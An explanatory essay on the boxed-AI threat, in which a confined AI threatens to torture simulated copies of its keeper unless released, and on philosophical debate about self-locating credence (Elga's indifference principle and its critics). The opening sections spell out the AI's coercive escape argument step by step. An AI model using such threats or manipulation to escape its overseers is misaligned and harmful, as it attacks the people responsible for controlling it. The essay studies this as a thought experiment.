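# Threats to torture simulated copies, and the chance that you are one of them

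## The threat and the question it raises

The boxed-AI threat is a thought experiment about self-locating belief, or belief about who, where or when one is. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2010. An artificial intelligence confined to a computer tells its keeper that it will torture simulated copies of him unless he sets it free, then asks how he knows that he is not one of the copies. Philosophers had already been arguing about a similar case for several years. Much of the disagreement over both cases is about whether a person who knows that he has exact duplicates should think it likely that he is one of them.

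Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligent AI, had earlier asked whether such an AI could talk its way out of confinement if it could only exchange text with a human. Armstrong's scenario uses this setting and describes one thing the AI might try.

### The threat in three steps

Armstrong named the keeper Dave. Dave sits at a text terminal and can release the AI, but he has just declined to. As he is about to leave, the AI tries one last time to persuade him.

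The AI threatens that unless Dave lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years, meaning years as the copies would experience them, however little time the computer needs. That adds up to several billion years of torture, and a compassionate Dave might give way at once. But so far the victims are other people, as in a hostage-taking, and a less compassionate Dave can reply that he does not care what happens to simulations.

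The AI then says that each copy will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and live through the same five minutes, with the same terminal, conversation and threat. Each copy will decide for itself whether to release the AI, and the AI will torture only those that refuse.

Finally it asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

Not caring about simulated people no longer protects Dave, because he may be one. Every copy remembers Dave's life, seems to itself to be sitting in a room outside the computer, and believes it is the original, the person whose states the AI copied. So the threat now applies to whoever hears it. The second step matters as much here as the third, because the AI punishes each copy for that copy's own answer, which gives a listener who is a copy something to lose by refusing.

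| | Dave opens the box | Dave refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Dave is the original | The AI escapes | The AI stays confined, and Dave walks away unharmed |
| Dave is a copy | Nothing changes outside, and the AI spares him | The AI tortures him for a thousand subjective years |

Only the original can release the AI, but the AI can punish only the copies for refusing. A purely selfish Dave would refuse if he were sure he was the original and give in if he were sure he was a copy, so his choice depends heavily on how likely each possibility is.

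Dave cannot conclude that he is the original just because the AI has only promised to make copies. Each copy relives the five minutes in full and hears the same promise in the same future tense, so it could also reason that no copies exist yet, and it would be wrong. The future tense does complicate the argument, because if the AI makes copies only after a refusal, their existence depends on what the original chooses. The argument is easier to assess if the copies are already running, and later retellings tend to set it up that way.

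Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation* is one of them. There the AI has already created a trillion simulated beings, and it adds a reward: endless euphoria for those who open the box, endless torment for those who do not. The reward changes what is at stake in the choice and has no bearing on who the listener is. Something else in the retelling does have a bearing. The trillion beings have memories of their "lives", apparently their own lives and not the listener's. If so, his memories already set him apart from nearly all of them, and it would take a more ambitious principle than Armstrong's version needs to make the odds a trillion to one. (Roko's basilisk, a better-known cousin of the scenario, involves a future AI that has threatened nobody.)

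### Four terms

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), gives the example of someone who is unsure whether the Yankees or the Dodgers won the 1955 World Series but leans towards the Yankees. They might have a credence of 0.7 in the Yankees and 0.3 in the Dodgers. Credences in rival possibilities that cover every case add up to 1.

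Self-locating belief is belief about one's own position in the world, rather than about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces it with a story by the philosopher John Perry. Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realizes that he is that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to deal with the sack only once he believed that he himself was making it. A common comparison is with a map that has no "you are here" arrow, where adding more streets does not help. The philosopher David Lewis imagined an extreme case in which two gods know every fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is. Dave could be in much the same position. He could know that the world contains one original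 and a million copies, and know everything that will happen to each of them, without knowing which one he is.

A centred world represents such a position. It consists of a possible world, meaning a complete way for things to be, together with one individual and one time in it. In Perry's other well-known example, a professor knows that the department meeting starts at noon but sits in his office until he comes to believe that it starts now. The world centred on the professor at 11:30 and the world centred on him at noon have the same history. They differ only in the position marked, but that difference is enough to make him get up. Someone who is unsure of his position can spread his credence over centred worlds, just as he would spread it over possible worlds when unsure of the facts.

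Two situations are subjectively indistinguishable when they feel the same from the inside, including any apparent memories. In Elga's example, a man called O'Leary is locked in the boot of his car overnight. He wakes briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he has forgotten the first waking. Each time, he can't tell which waking it is. At 1:00 he remembers no earlier waking, but that isn't evidence that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Apparent memories count whether or not they are accurate, so a copy that seems to remember Dave's childhood without having lived it can be in a state indistinguishable from Dave's.

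### The argument

With N standing for the number of copies, the reasoning behind the AI's question runs as follows.

1. The AI has made N copies of Dave, and they exist in the same world as he does.
2. The copies are conscious.
3. Each copy's experiences, apparent memories included, match Dave's.
4. Someone who knows that several people in his world have experiences matching his own should give equal credence to being each of them.
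5. So Dave's credence that he is a copy should be N/(N+1).

Premise 4 is Elga's indifference principle, which says that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and represent subjectively indistinguishable predicaments. Without the restriction to a single possible world, the principle would require everyone to think it exactly as likely that they are a brain in a vat, in some possible world where such a brain has their experiences, as that they are living the life they seem to be living. Elga calls that stronger claim absurd. The restricted principle still applies to Dave, because premise 1 puts the copies in his own world, where he believes they exist.

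The fraction in line 5 is simple arithmetic. There are N+1 people Dave might be, namely the original and the N copies. His credences in being each of them must add up to 1, and by premise 4 they are equal, so each is 1/(N+1). Adding up the shares of all the copies gives

credence of being a copy = N × 1/(N+1) = N/(N+1).

With one copy, Dave's probability of being a copy is 1/2. With a million copies it is 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 0.999999, which leaves him roughly one chance in a million of being the original. The first copy makes the largest difference, raising the probability from 0 to 1/2, and nine copies raise it to 0.9. Going from a thousand copies to a million adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, so if Dave accepts the premises, the AI can barely raise his credence further by claiming enormous numbers of copies.

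Elga illustrates the case of large N with a story he credits to Hartry Field. A maintenance man is dusting brains in vats when he notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labeled as depicting a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If he is sure that a great many of the brains are in states he could not tell from his own, the indifference principle entails that he should be confident he is one of them. He reaches the same conclusion as Dave even though nobody is threatening him, so line 5 is a claim about what to believe and does not depend on the blackmail.

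The argument has force because Dave seems to need evidence to justify a low credence that he is a copy, and he has trouble finding any. He can point to his memories, the feel of the chair and his strong sense of being real, but every copy could point to the same things and would be wrong to conclude that it was the original. Still, the fraction depends on the first three premises. N/(N+1) is the credence Dave should have if they are all true, so if he doubts any of them, his overall credence that he is a copy should be lower.

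### What each reply denies

The main replies attach to different lines of the argument:

- Against premise 1: the AI is bluffing, or it lacks the computing power to make the copies.
- Against premise 2: a simulated brain feels nothing, so there is nobody inside the computer for Dave to be.
- Against premise 3: an AI that knows Dave only through a text terminal cannot have learnt enough to reproduce his memories.
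- Against premise 4: Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, argues that principles of this sort usually confuse risk with uncertainty, treating unknown odds as known ones.
- Against the support for premise 4: Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that Elga's case for it is circular.
- Against premise 4 again: Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that reason never compels any particular division of credence among duplicates in the same world.
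- Against no premise at all: Dave should refuse whatever his credence of being a copy.

The first reply that occurs to most people is probably that the AI is bluffing, and in practice it may be the best one. Vice notes how hard it is to judge whether an AI is lying without knowing its motives. Armstrong partly anticipated this reply, since he also asked readers to consider an AI that Dave knows, from how it was designed, to be trustworthy. That assumption rules out the reply in the thought experiment but does not weaken it in other situations.

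The three objections to premise 4 have different consequences for Dave. If Azhar and colleagues are right that one argument for the principle is circular, the principle could still be true, and another argument might support it. Adlam goes further in *Questioning Self-Location*, arguing that no process places a person in one of his duplicates, so there is no such process to determine the right credences. She concludes that people faced with arguments that they are probably simulated may give more credence to being unsimulated. On her view, reason requires neither assignment, so Dave may think he is probably the original or that he is almost certainly a copy.

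### Three questions

Discussions of the threat often fail to separate three questions: whether the copies exist, whether Dave is one of them if they do, and what he should do.

Whether the copies exist is an ordinary question about the world, which an engineer outside the box could settle by examining the machine. If they exist, Dave also faces the self-locating question of which one he is. The engineer's report couldn't settle that, because the original and every copy could read it and still wonder which one he was. What Dave should do depends on his answers to both questions, his values, and how beliefs and values should guide action. The central character of Elga's paper is a villain who is told that his duplicate will be tortured unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga separates belief from action at the start of the paper, and his indifference principle covers only belief.

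Many quick responses answer one of these questions but seem to answer another. "It could never run that many simulations" is about whether the copies exist, and doesn't help Dave work out whether he is one if they do. "I would pull the plug" is about what to do, and is compatible with any credence about being a copy. Dave might be certain that he is the original and still open the box out of pity for the copies, or he might have a credence of 0.999999 that he is a copy and still refuse because he cares more about keeping the AI confined than about what happens to him.

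A low credence doesn't make refusal easy either. Suppose someone persuades Dave to lower his credence from 0.999999 to 0.01. He still faces a 1% chance of being tortured for a thousand years, and a selfish man might well open the box to avoid that.

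## The case that you may well be one of the copies

Dave's credence of N/(N+1) depends on the premise that he should think himself equally likely to be each of the people whose experiences match his. Most people find this natural with two duplicates, but with a million it makes him almost certain that he is a copy, so the premise needs an argument. Elga tried to prove it in his paper on Dr Evil. The preprint is from August 2002, eight years before Armstrong's scenario. The duplicate in Elga's case is a man in a laboratory, and no AI or simulation is involved.

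### Dr Evil's choice

Dr Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, ready to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), who have made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation inside their laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr Evil's at every moment, so both men are now reading the message. It is addressed only to "Sir", because a name would reveal which of them was reading. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise they will torture him. Dr Evil knows that the PDF never send false or misleading messages.

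The Dr Evil case avoids much of what complicates the boxed-AI threat. Elga stipulates that the duplicate already exists and has matching experiences. Nobody has to wonder whether a computer can feel pain, and Dr Evil has no reason to suspect a bluff. The remaining question is how he should divide his credence.

Elga describes two ways Dr Evil might reason. In the first, he decides before the message arrives that duplicates are no concern of his. He is sure who he is and that nobody can take the battlestation. If the PDF make a duplicate, the duplicate will wrongly be just as sure that he is Dr Evil, but that is the duplicate's bad luck. This resembles Dave's first reply to the AI, that he does not care what happens to simulations.

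Dr Evil might reason differently once he is reading the message. He and Dup are now in exactly the same state, so he should be unsure which of them he is. If he is Dup and refuses, the PDF will torture him. His plans are not worth that risk, so he should surrender.

Elga thinks the argument for surrender is correct. Dr Evil could reasonably be certain of his identity before the message came, but he should lose that certainty when he reads it, even though nothing in it suggests that he is Dup rather than Dr Evil.

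### Why his memories do not settle it

Dr Evil will want to reply that he remembers being Dr Evil. Elga answers with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's case of O'Leary, who wakes twice in a car boot and can't tell the two wakings apart. When O'Leary wakes at 1:00, an objector might tell him to trust his memory and conclude that, since he remembers no earlier waking, there probably wasn't one and it is probably 1:00.

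Elga agrees that people should normally trust their memories. If you don't remember anyone tickling you in the last five minutes, you can be confident that nobody did. But if you were sure that tickling made so little impression on you that you would already have forgotten it, having no memory of it would not be evidence that it didn't happen. Likewise, O'Leary's lack of any memory of an earlier waking is not evidence that there wasn't one.

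Elga also puts the point in terms of how often a state of mind occurs. At 9:00, just after someone has shut him in the boot, O'Leary is confident that his current state occurs only once in history. At 1:00 he is confident that his current state occurs twice, and that on one of those occasions he has already woken and forgotten it. Knowing this should undermine his trust in his memory of whether he has woken before. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Elga gives a more ordinary example, also Stalnaker's, of someone who wakes at 3:00 and 4:00 most nights, forgets each waking, and wonders which it is before looking at the clock.

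Elga treats Dr Evil's uncertainty about who he is like O'Leary's uncertainty about what time it is. After reading the message, Dr Evil is confident that Dr Evil and a duplicate are in the same state of mind. Both seem to remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, though the duplicate never did. So finding such memories in his own mind gives him no reason to think he is Dr Evil rather than the duplicate.

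If Dr Evil stops trusting his memories, he seems to lose his reasons for believing that the PDF are honest, and so for believing that Dup exists. Elga replies that he can still trust them as an accurate record of what happened to Dr Evil, but should doubt whether he is the person it happened to. Elga compares this with knowing that you have just received a transplant of somebody else's childhood memories, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. You should believe that somebody once held such a bear, but that it wasn't you.

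This reply assumes that Dr Evil believes in technology for copying people but not in technology for inventing memories. Dave is less justified in ruling out invented memories, since an AI that can simulate his whole mind might also be able to make up his past. If Dave took that possibility seriously, he would also have to doubt much of what he remembers about the AI.

### The indifference principle

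O'Leary's case shows at most that Dr Evil should be unsure who he is. It doesn't show how unsure he should be, since a credence of 0.99 in being Dr Evil would still count as unsure. Elga's indifference principle assigns equal credence to similar centred worlds, meaning those that belong to the same possible world and feel the same from the inside. O'Leary should therefore give credence 1/2 each to its being 1:00 and its being 2:00, and Dr Evil should give credence 1/2 each to being Dr Evil and being Dup.

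Elga rejects a stronger claim that drops the restriction to a single possible world. But one possible world can be more plausible than another, for example because it fits a known chance better or is much simpler, and a person can then reasonably give it more credence.

*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) illustrates the difference with the Sleeping Beauty problem, on which Elga wrote an earlier paper. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. All three possible wakings feel the same to her. The stronger claim would give each waking a credence of 1/3, so Beauty's credence in heads would be 1/3 whether the coin had a 1/4 chance of heads or hardly ever landed heads.

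Under Elga's principle, only the two tails wakings must get equal credence, because only they belong to the same possible world. To get a credence in heads, he also assumes that if Beauty learnt it was Monday, her credences in heads and tails should match the coin's chances. If the coin has a 1/4 chance of heads, her credence in the Monday tails waking should therefore be three times her credence in the heads waking. The Tuesday waking gets the same credence as the Monday tails waking, so the heads waking gets 1/7 and each tails waking gets 3/7. A coin with different chances would give different credences.

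For the same reason, the principle by itself gives Dave no reason to believe that the AI has made any copies.

### The proof

Elga starts with a case called Duplication. While Al is asleep, researchers make a duplicate of him in a duplicate environment. The next morning, Al and the duplicate wake in subjectively indistinguishable states. Al knew the plan in advance and is unsure only which of the two he is. Elga argues that Al should give each possibility a probability of 1/2.

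Duplication involves no known chances to calculate with, so Elga adds a coin toss. In Toss and Duplication, the researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads while Al sleeps, then duplicate him however it lands. Since the toss doesn't affect the duplication, Al's opinion about who he is should be the same as in Duplication. If Elga can show that Al should think he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate in Toss and Duplication, the same will follow for Duplication.

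The proof has three premises about what Al should believe when he wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. His credence in heads, supposing that he is Al, should be 10%.
3. His credence in heads, supposing that either the coin landed heads and he is Al or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, should be 10%.

Elga regards the first two premises as uncontroversial. Al knew the chance of heads before he fell asleep, and he has learned nothing about the toss by waking up. The researchers make the duplicate in the same way after heads as after tails, so he would also learn nothing about the toss by finding out that he is Al. The third premise is controversial, but it helps to see first what follows from all three.

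Al divides his credence among four centred worlds. HA is his credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al, HD that it landed heads and he is the duplicate, TA that it landed tails and he is Al, and TD that it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

By premise 2, HA/(HA + TA) = 0.1, so TA = 9 × HA.

By premise 3, HA/(HA + TD) = 0.1, so TD = 9 × HA.

TA and TD are therefore equal. His credence in tails is 0.9 by premise 1, so each is 0.45. HA is a ninth of that, or 0.05, and HD is the rest of the 0.1 for heads, also 0.05.

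| | He is Al | He is the duplicate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Tails | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The numbers satisfy all three premises. Al's total credence in heads is 0.10. If he supposes that he is Al, his credence in heads is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. The same is true if he supposes that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. The proof works for any chance of heads other than 0 or 1. The stronger claim that Elga rejects would put 0.25 in each of the four cells. Al's credence in heads would then be 0.5, even though he knows that the coin lands heads one time in ten.

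Premises 1 and 2 alone would allow Al to think he is more likely to be Al than the duplicate. Suppose he is 90% confident that he is Al. His credences could then be 0.09 for heads and Al, 0.81 for tails and Al, 0.01 for heads and the duplicate, and 0.09 for tails and the duplicate. His credence in heads is still 10%, both overall and on the supposition that he is Al. But on the supposition in premise 3, it is 0.09 out of 0.18, or 50%. The proof therefore depends on premise 3 to rule out uneven credences between being Al and being the duplicate.

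Premise 3 is not obvious, because information of this kind is often evidence about how a coin landed. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) compares the case to a lottery. Suppose you learn that either the coin landed heads and your ticket won, or it landed tails and your ticket lost. Tickets nearly always lose, so you should become much more confident that the coin landed tails. Elga has to show that the case of Al and his duplicate is different.

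### Why Elga accepts the third premise

He does so with another case, Coma. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but in the morning they wake only one of the two and put the other into a coma. They wake Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails.

Whoever wakes in Coma knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. This is the supposition in premise 3. Elga therefore argues that a person who wakes in Coma has the same evidence about the coin as someone who wakes in Toss and Duplication and then learns that this supposition is true. If the credence in heads should be 10% in Coma, premise 3 is correct.

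Elga adds an intermediate case for readers who doubt that the two cases match. In Delayed Coma, Al and the duplicate both wake, and five minutes later the researchers put one of them into a coma, again according to the toss. Anyone still awake after that is plainly in the same position as someone who woke in Toss and Duplication and then learnt something more. Elga then shortens the delay to thirty seconds and finally to zero, which makes the case Coma. He argues that the credence in heads should not change along the way.

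Elga argues that Al's credence in heads should be 10% in Coma. Before Al slept, he was sure that the chance of heads was 10%, so his credence should have been 10% too. Elga claims that Al neither gains nor loses any information relevant to the toss when he wakes, so his credence should not change. Azhar and colleagues reply that this claim assumes the conclusion. Weatherson replies that waking makes the odds of heads unclear, and Adlam questions the step from Coma back to Toss and Duplication.

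Elga considers the objection that Al should trust his memories. Al wakes remembering his childhood as Al. If he trusts those memories, he should conclude that he is Al and, since the researchers wake Al only after heads, that the coin landed heads.

Elga imagines Al the night before, having trouble getting to sleep because he knows that tails will put him in a coma and that tails is much more likely than heads. On the objector's view, if Al wakes, he should announce with relief, "I made it!" The duplicate has the same memories, so he should say the same if he wakes instead. Al could therefore work out in advance that whoever wakes ought to be confident the coin landed heads, however it actually landed. If the researchers ran the experiment a hundred times, the duplicate would wake in about ninety of them and be wrong each time.

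Elga argues that the mistake is the same as in O'Leary's case. Al knew that somebody would wake in exactly this state however the coin landed, so being in this state gives him no evidence about how it landed.

Elga credits a more moderate objection to the philosopher Jim Pryor, and it is harder to answer with the "I made it!" story. The objection is that Al's knowledge of the set-up weakens his trust in his memories without removing it. In Toss and Duplication, he might then be 60% confident that he is Al, which would make his credence in heads in Coma about 14%. He would feel slightly encouraged on waking, which does not seem ridiculous. Elga rejects this view but gives no separate argument against it, so his case here depends on the claim that waking gives Al no information about the toss.

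### Arguments that do not use the coin

Even if the proof fails, the indifference principle may still be true. In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, David Builes defends a version of it without relying on coin tosses. His starting case, Two Rooms, has two indistinguishable rooms with a duplicate in each. Both people know the set-up, and Builes asks how confident each should be of being in the first room. He says a credence of 0.281 would be consistent, but 1/2 seems to be the only answer that isn't arbitrary.

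Builes then considers the usual reasons for favouring one hypothesis over another, such as that it is simpler or explains more. These reasons don't seem to apply when two hypotheses describe the same world and differ only in which person you are. Even if one of the two positions is in some sense simpler, somebody occupies each of them on both hypotheses. It is hard to see why an account of the world would be simpler if you had the simpler position and your duplicate had the other, rather than the other way round.

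He also points out that uneven credences produce an odd disagreement. Suppose the person in the second room will soon be tortured. If you think you are more likely to be in the first room, your duplicate, who has the same evidence, will also think he is more likely to be there. Each of you then thinks that he is probably safe and that the other will probably be tortured. If you both divide your credence evenly, you agree about the risk to each of you.

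This counts against Dr Evil's plan to ignore the message, because he accepts in advance that Dup will reason just as he does and be wrong. But it is not a proof. Builes says only that such a disagreement can seem strange, and someone can accept it without contradicting himself.

In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2014) derive equal credence for ordinary duplicates from a more general principle, which they also use to explain probabilities in quantum mechanics. They too use Dr Evil as an example. Azhar and colleagues think Elga's proof is circular, but still consider equal credence a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either possibility. They agree that Dr Evil should surrender, provided he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

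### From one duplicate to many

Al in Duplication is unsure about only one thing, whereas a real person in his place would be unsure about thousands. To handle this, Elga's appendix considers any two similar centred worlds that Al might be in, and supposes that he is in one of them. The only open question is then which one, so Elga can add a coin and run the same proof. It shows that Al should give the two worlds equal credence on that supposition, and it follows that he should do so without it. The same reasoning works for O'Leary, who is unsure about the time.

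Weatherson rejects the proof of the special case but accepts the step from it to the general one. He also thinks the principle needs a stronger wording. He imagines Leslie, a scientist in O'Leary's situation who does not know the exact half-life of an element she has discovered. A centred world specifies every detail, including the half-life. Because there are infinitely many possible values, she may give each exact one a credence of zero. All her centred worlds then have zero credence, so she satisfies the principle even if she is certain for no reason that this is her second waking. Weatherson would fix this by applying indifference directly to broader hypotheses such as "this is my first waking". Without this change, he notes, Dr Evil could avoid the principle's conclusion by hearing about a new element and not asking for its half-life.

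The principle applies to every pair of similar centred worlds, so if a world contains one original and N duplicates, all N+1 possibilities get equal credence.

Elga's example in the interview with Carroll uses the transporter from *Star Trek*. You step in, the machine destroys your body, and it builds a hundred duplicates in identical receiving rooms. One is on the *Enterprise*, where something pleasant will happen a few minutes later, and the other ninety-nine are on ships called the *Potemkin*, where something unpleasant will happen. You know exactly what will happen to each of the hundred people, so no fact about the world is left uncertain. Elga asks whether, as you step in, you should feel like someone facing a 50% chance of something bad or a 99% chance. If you should give equal credence to being each duplicate, you should feel like someone facing a 99% chance.

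Field used his story of the maintenance man dusting vats as a case in which it is reasonable to wonder whether one is a brain in a vat. Elga's principle supports this, and it implies that the man's credence that he is in a vat should depend only on how many of the brains have the same experiences and apparent memories as he does. If only three brains in a hall of a thousand vats do, his credence should be 3/4.

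Elga concludes that Dr Evil should surrender. He is somewhat uncomfortable with this conclusion because, on his view, either side could change the odds by making more duplicates.

### Two kinds of sceptical hypothesis

Philosophers have long discussed the possibility that you are a brain in a vat, and most people feel free to ignore it. Elga thinks they are right to ignore only one version of it, in which nothing exists except a single deluded brain. If that were true, your senses would have misled you about nearly everything, including whether there are other people or a planet to live on. Your evidence can't rule this out, but Elga holds that you may reasonably give it very little credence.

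Field's maintenance man faces a different hypothesis. If he is one of the brains, he is still right that there is a hall of vats, that the program has that label, and that a man is going round dusting. He is wrong only about which person in this world he is. Elga calls such hypotheses self-locating. They arise only for someone who believes that his current state of mind occurs more than once, and Elga's principle rules out a bias against them.

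The difference arises because the principle applies only within a single possible world. It doesn't cover a separate universe containing one deluded brain. But the brains in the hall are in the same world as the man who dusts them, so he can't assume that he is probably the man and not one of the brains. Dave can therefore dismiss the idea that a demon has deceived him all his life, but he still has to take the AI's question seriously.

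Someone facing such a threat could keep believing that he is the original by doubting that there are any copies. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, point out that a principle like Elga's allows a person to start with an extremely high credence that nobody shares his experiences. It rules out believing both that he has many duplicates and that he is probably the original. They find this awkward, because if engineers began to develop a way of putting people's brains in vats, people determined to believe that they are not deceived might have to be confident that the project would fail, or that humanity would end first, however well the work seemed to be going. Dr Evil cannot doubt that the copies exist, because he knows that the PDF tell the truth.

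Everyone may be in the maintenance man's position. On some theories that cosmologists take seriously, the universe is so large that random fluctuations produce countless conscious brains, known as Boltzmann brains, many of which briefly duplicate your state of mind. If you believed such a theory and accepted the indifference principle, you should think you are very probably a Boltzmann brain. In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) works through what follows if the principle is true and what follows if it is false, but declines to say which it is.

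Elga told Carroll that if he had to choose, he would still give equal credence to each of the hundred people in the transporter case, but that he is "a lot less confident" than he used to be, in large part because of Boltzmann brains. He finds it hard to accept that there might be no right answer. He imagines a door outside each receiving room that leads to a pizza party on the *Enterprise* but into outer space on the *Potemkin*. He thinks there must be some answer to whether it is reasonable to open the door.

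## The case that matching experiences do not make the odds even

Someone can agree with Elga that Dr Evil should be unsure who he is and still deny that the odds are even. Azhar and colleagues argue that Elga assumes even odds in his proof of them. Weatherson argues that matching experiences don't justify any precise odds. Other philosophers hold that an original and a copy have different evidence, even though their experiences feel the same.

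### Whether the proof is circular

Elga's proof depends on Coma, a thought experiment in which researchers wake Al if a coin lands heads and his duplicate if it lands tails. Elga holds that Al learns nothing about the toss from waking, so Al's credence in heads should stay at 10%.

Azhar and colleagues reply that Al's information has changed in two ways. He went to bed certain that he was Al, and now he can't tell whether he is Al or the duplicate. He has also learnt that if he is Al, the coin landed heads, and if he is the duplicate, it landed tails. So any opinion he has about who he is commits him to an opinion about the coin.

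They calculate the effect with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of new information. Let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al in the version where both men wake. His credence in heads when he wakes in Coma should then be

0.1 × *a* / (0.1 × *a* + 0.9 × (1 − *a*)).

The top line is his credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al. The bottom line adds the only other possibility left open in Coma, that the coin landed tails and he is the duplicate. The result depends heavily on *a*:

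| Credence in being Al when both men wake | Credence in heads on waking in Coma |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |

Every row is consistent with Elga's first two premises, but only the row for 0.5 gives the 10% that his third premise requires. Azhar and colleagues conclude that Al could justify the third premise only by assuming that he is equally likely to be either man. They also go through Elga's proof with their formula in place of his third premise, and the resulting credence in being Al is the same as the one they started with.

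Elga replied by email that someone could avoid the circle by accepting the third premise without an argument, as long as they found it appealing for some reason other than indifference. Azhar and colleagues agree, but they don't find the premise appealing in that way. They and Elga also agree that intelligent people may differ about this.

In Coma, a credence of 10% in heads may have some independent appeal because of how often the people who wake would be right. Over a hundred runs, somebody would wake every time, and the coin would land heads about ten times. If everyone who woke had a credence of 0.5 in heads, they would be far too confident of heads. This seems to support 10% without mentioning who wakes. But it counts the duplicate's wakings together with Al's. A man who already thinks he is probably Al can say that somebody else makes most of those mistakes, so the argument is likely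 to persuade only people who were already inclined to treat the two men alike.

That man also faces a difficulty. Dogramaci and colleagues examine views that replace indifference with a bias towards some positions, and find that bias leads to puzzles about deferring to known chances and about reflection, roughly the principle that your credence now should match the credence you expect to have later. Coma gives an idea of the puzzle about chance. A man who leans 90% towards being Al knows that the coin had a 10% chance of heads and has seen nothing of the toss, yet he ends up thinking that heads is as likely as tails.

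Azhar and colleagues object only to the proof. They still accept even odds as a default, agree that Dr Evil ought to surrender, and plan to use a similar principle to assess cosmological theories. But they deny that he would be inconsistent if he stayed 90% sure that he was Dr Evil. Even then, refusing to surrender would carry a 10% risk of torture, so he should refuse only if torture would be less than nine times as bad for him as surrendering.

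### Equal treatment without a number

Weatherson rejects the default that Azhar and colleagues accept. He relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty, which he takes from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces a risk, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots a credence of 1/37. But nobody has good reason to choose a particular credence for a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson calls this uncertainty, and it comes in degrees.

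A person can face a risk without knowing the chance. Suppose the roulette player turns away just as the ball lands. The chance that it is in slot 18 is now either 1 or 0, and she doesn't know which. She should still give slot 18 a credence of 1/37, because she still has her good reason for that number.

Weatherson thinks we start out uncertain, and that it takes some achievement to be able to treat a question as one of risk. An indifference principle lets people skip this step. When O'Leary wakes in the dark, he has no evidence that favours 1:00 over 2:00. Weatherson denies that this lack of evidence is evidence that the two times are equally likely, and he objects to a rule that turns ignorance into a guide to action.

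Picking uneven odds would be no better for O'Leary. Weatherson suggests representing O'Leary's state of mind with a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a credence to every claim and obeys the laws of probability. If all the functions give a claim the same number, he has an ordinary credence in it. If they give it different numbers, his credence is a range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. A wider range represents greater uncertainty. When he learns something new, he revises every function in the usual way.

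For one original and one copy, the set might include these three functions and all those in between:

| "I am the original" | "I am the copy" |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each row adds up to 1. Across the whole set, the probability of each claim ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The person therefore treats the two possibilities alike but does not regard them as equally likely, since most of the functions assign them different probabilities. Ranges of 0.4 to 0.6 or 0 to 1 would be just as symmetrical.

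This is a good answer to the argument that 1/2 is the only credence that isn't arbitrary. But someone who settles on a range of 0.2 to 0.8 has to explain why they didn't choose 0.3 to 0.7. The range from 0 to 1 avoids that question, but it amounts to having no opinion.

If Dave treats everyone alike, he must have the same range of credences for being each of the N+1 people. The bottom of that range can't be higher than 1/(N+1), or his credences would add up to more than 1. His range for being a copy must therefore reach at least N/(N+1), which is about 0.999999 for a million copies, though it may also extend down to 0. So on Weatherson's view, when there are many copies, Dave can decline to say how likely it is that he is one, but he can't be confident that he is the original. Adlam would allow him that confidence, because she thinks reason doesn't require any particular assignment of credences.

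Weatherson uses the same idea to explain where Elga goes wrong about Coma. He accepts that the third premise would follow if Al's credence in heads should stay at 10%, but denies that it should stay there. In his example, Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to back. Jane knows his method but nothing about the horses, so her credence that the die landed on 2 is 1/6, while her credence that horse 2 will win is a wide range. Then she hears Mack celebrating his win next door. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so her credence about the die becomes a wide range as well. The celebration gives her no reason to think a 2 more or less likely than before, but it links the die roll to a race whose odds she doesn't know.

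When Al wakes, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If his credence in being Al ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the formula above gives him a credence in heads from about 0.03 to about 0.31. That range includes the original 10%, but he has no reason to single it out. Elga is right that Al has no reason to raise or lower his credence, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to leave it at 10%.

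He adds that Al wakes to colours, aches and stray thoughts that he could not have predicted, and can't be sure that these have nothing to do with which man he is. This argument is less persuasive, because Al knows from the set-up that his duplicate would have woken in the same state, so it is hard to see how these experiences could favour either possibility.

### Coloured cells and infinite duplicates

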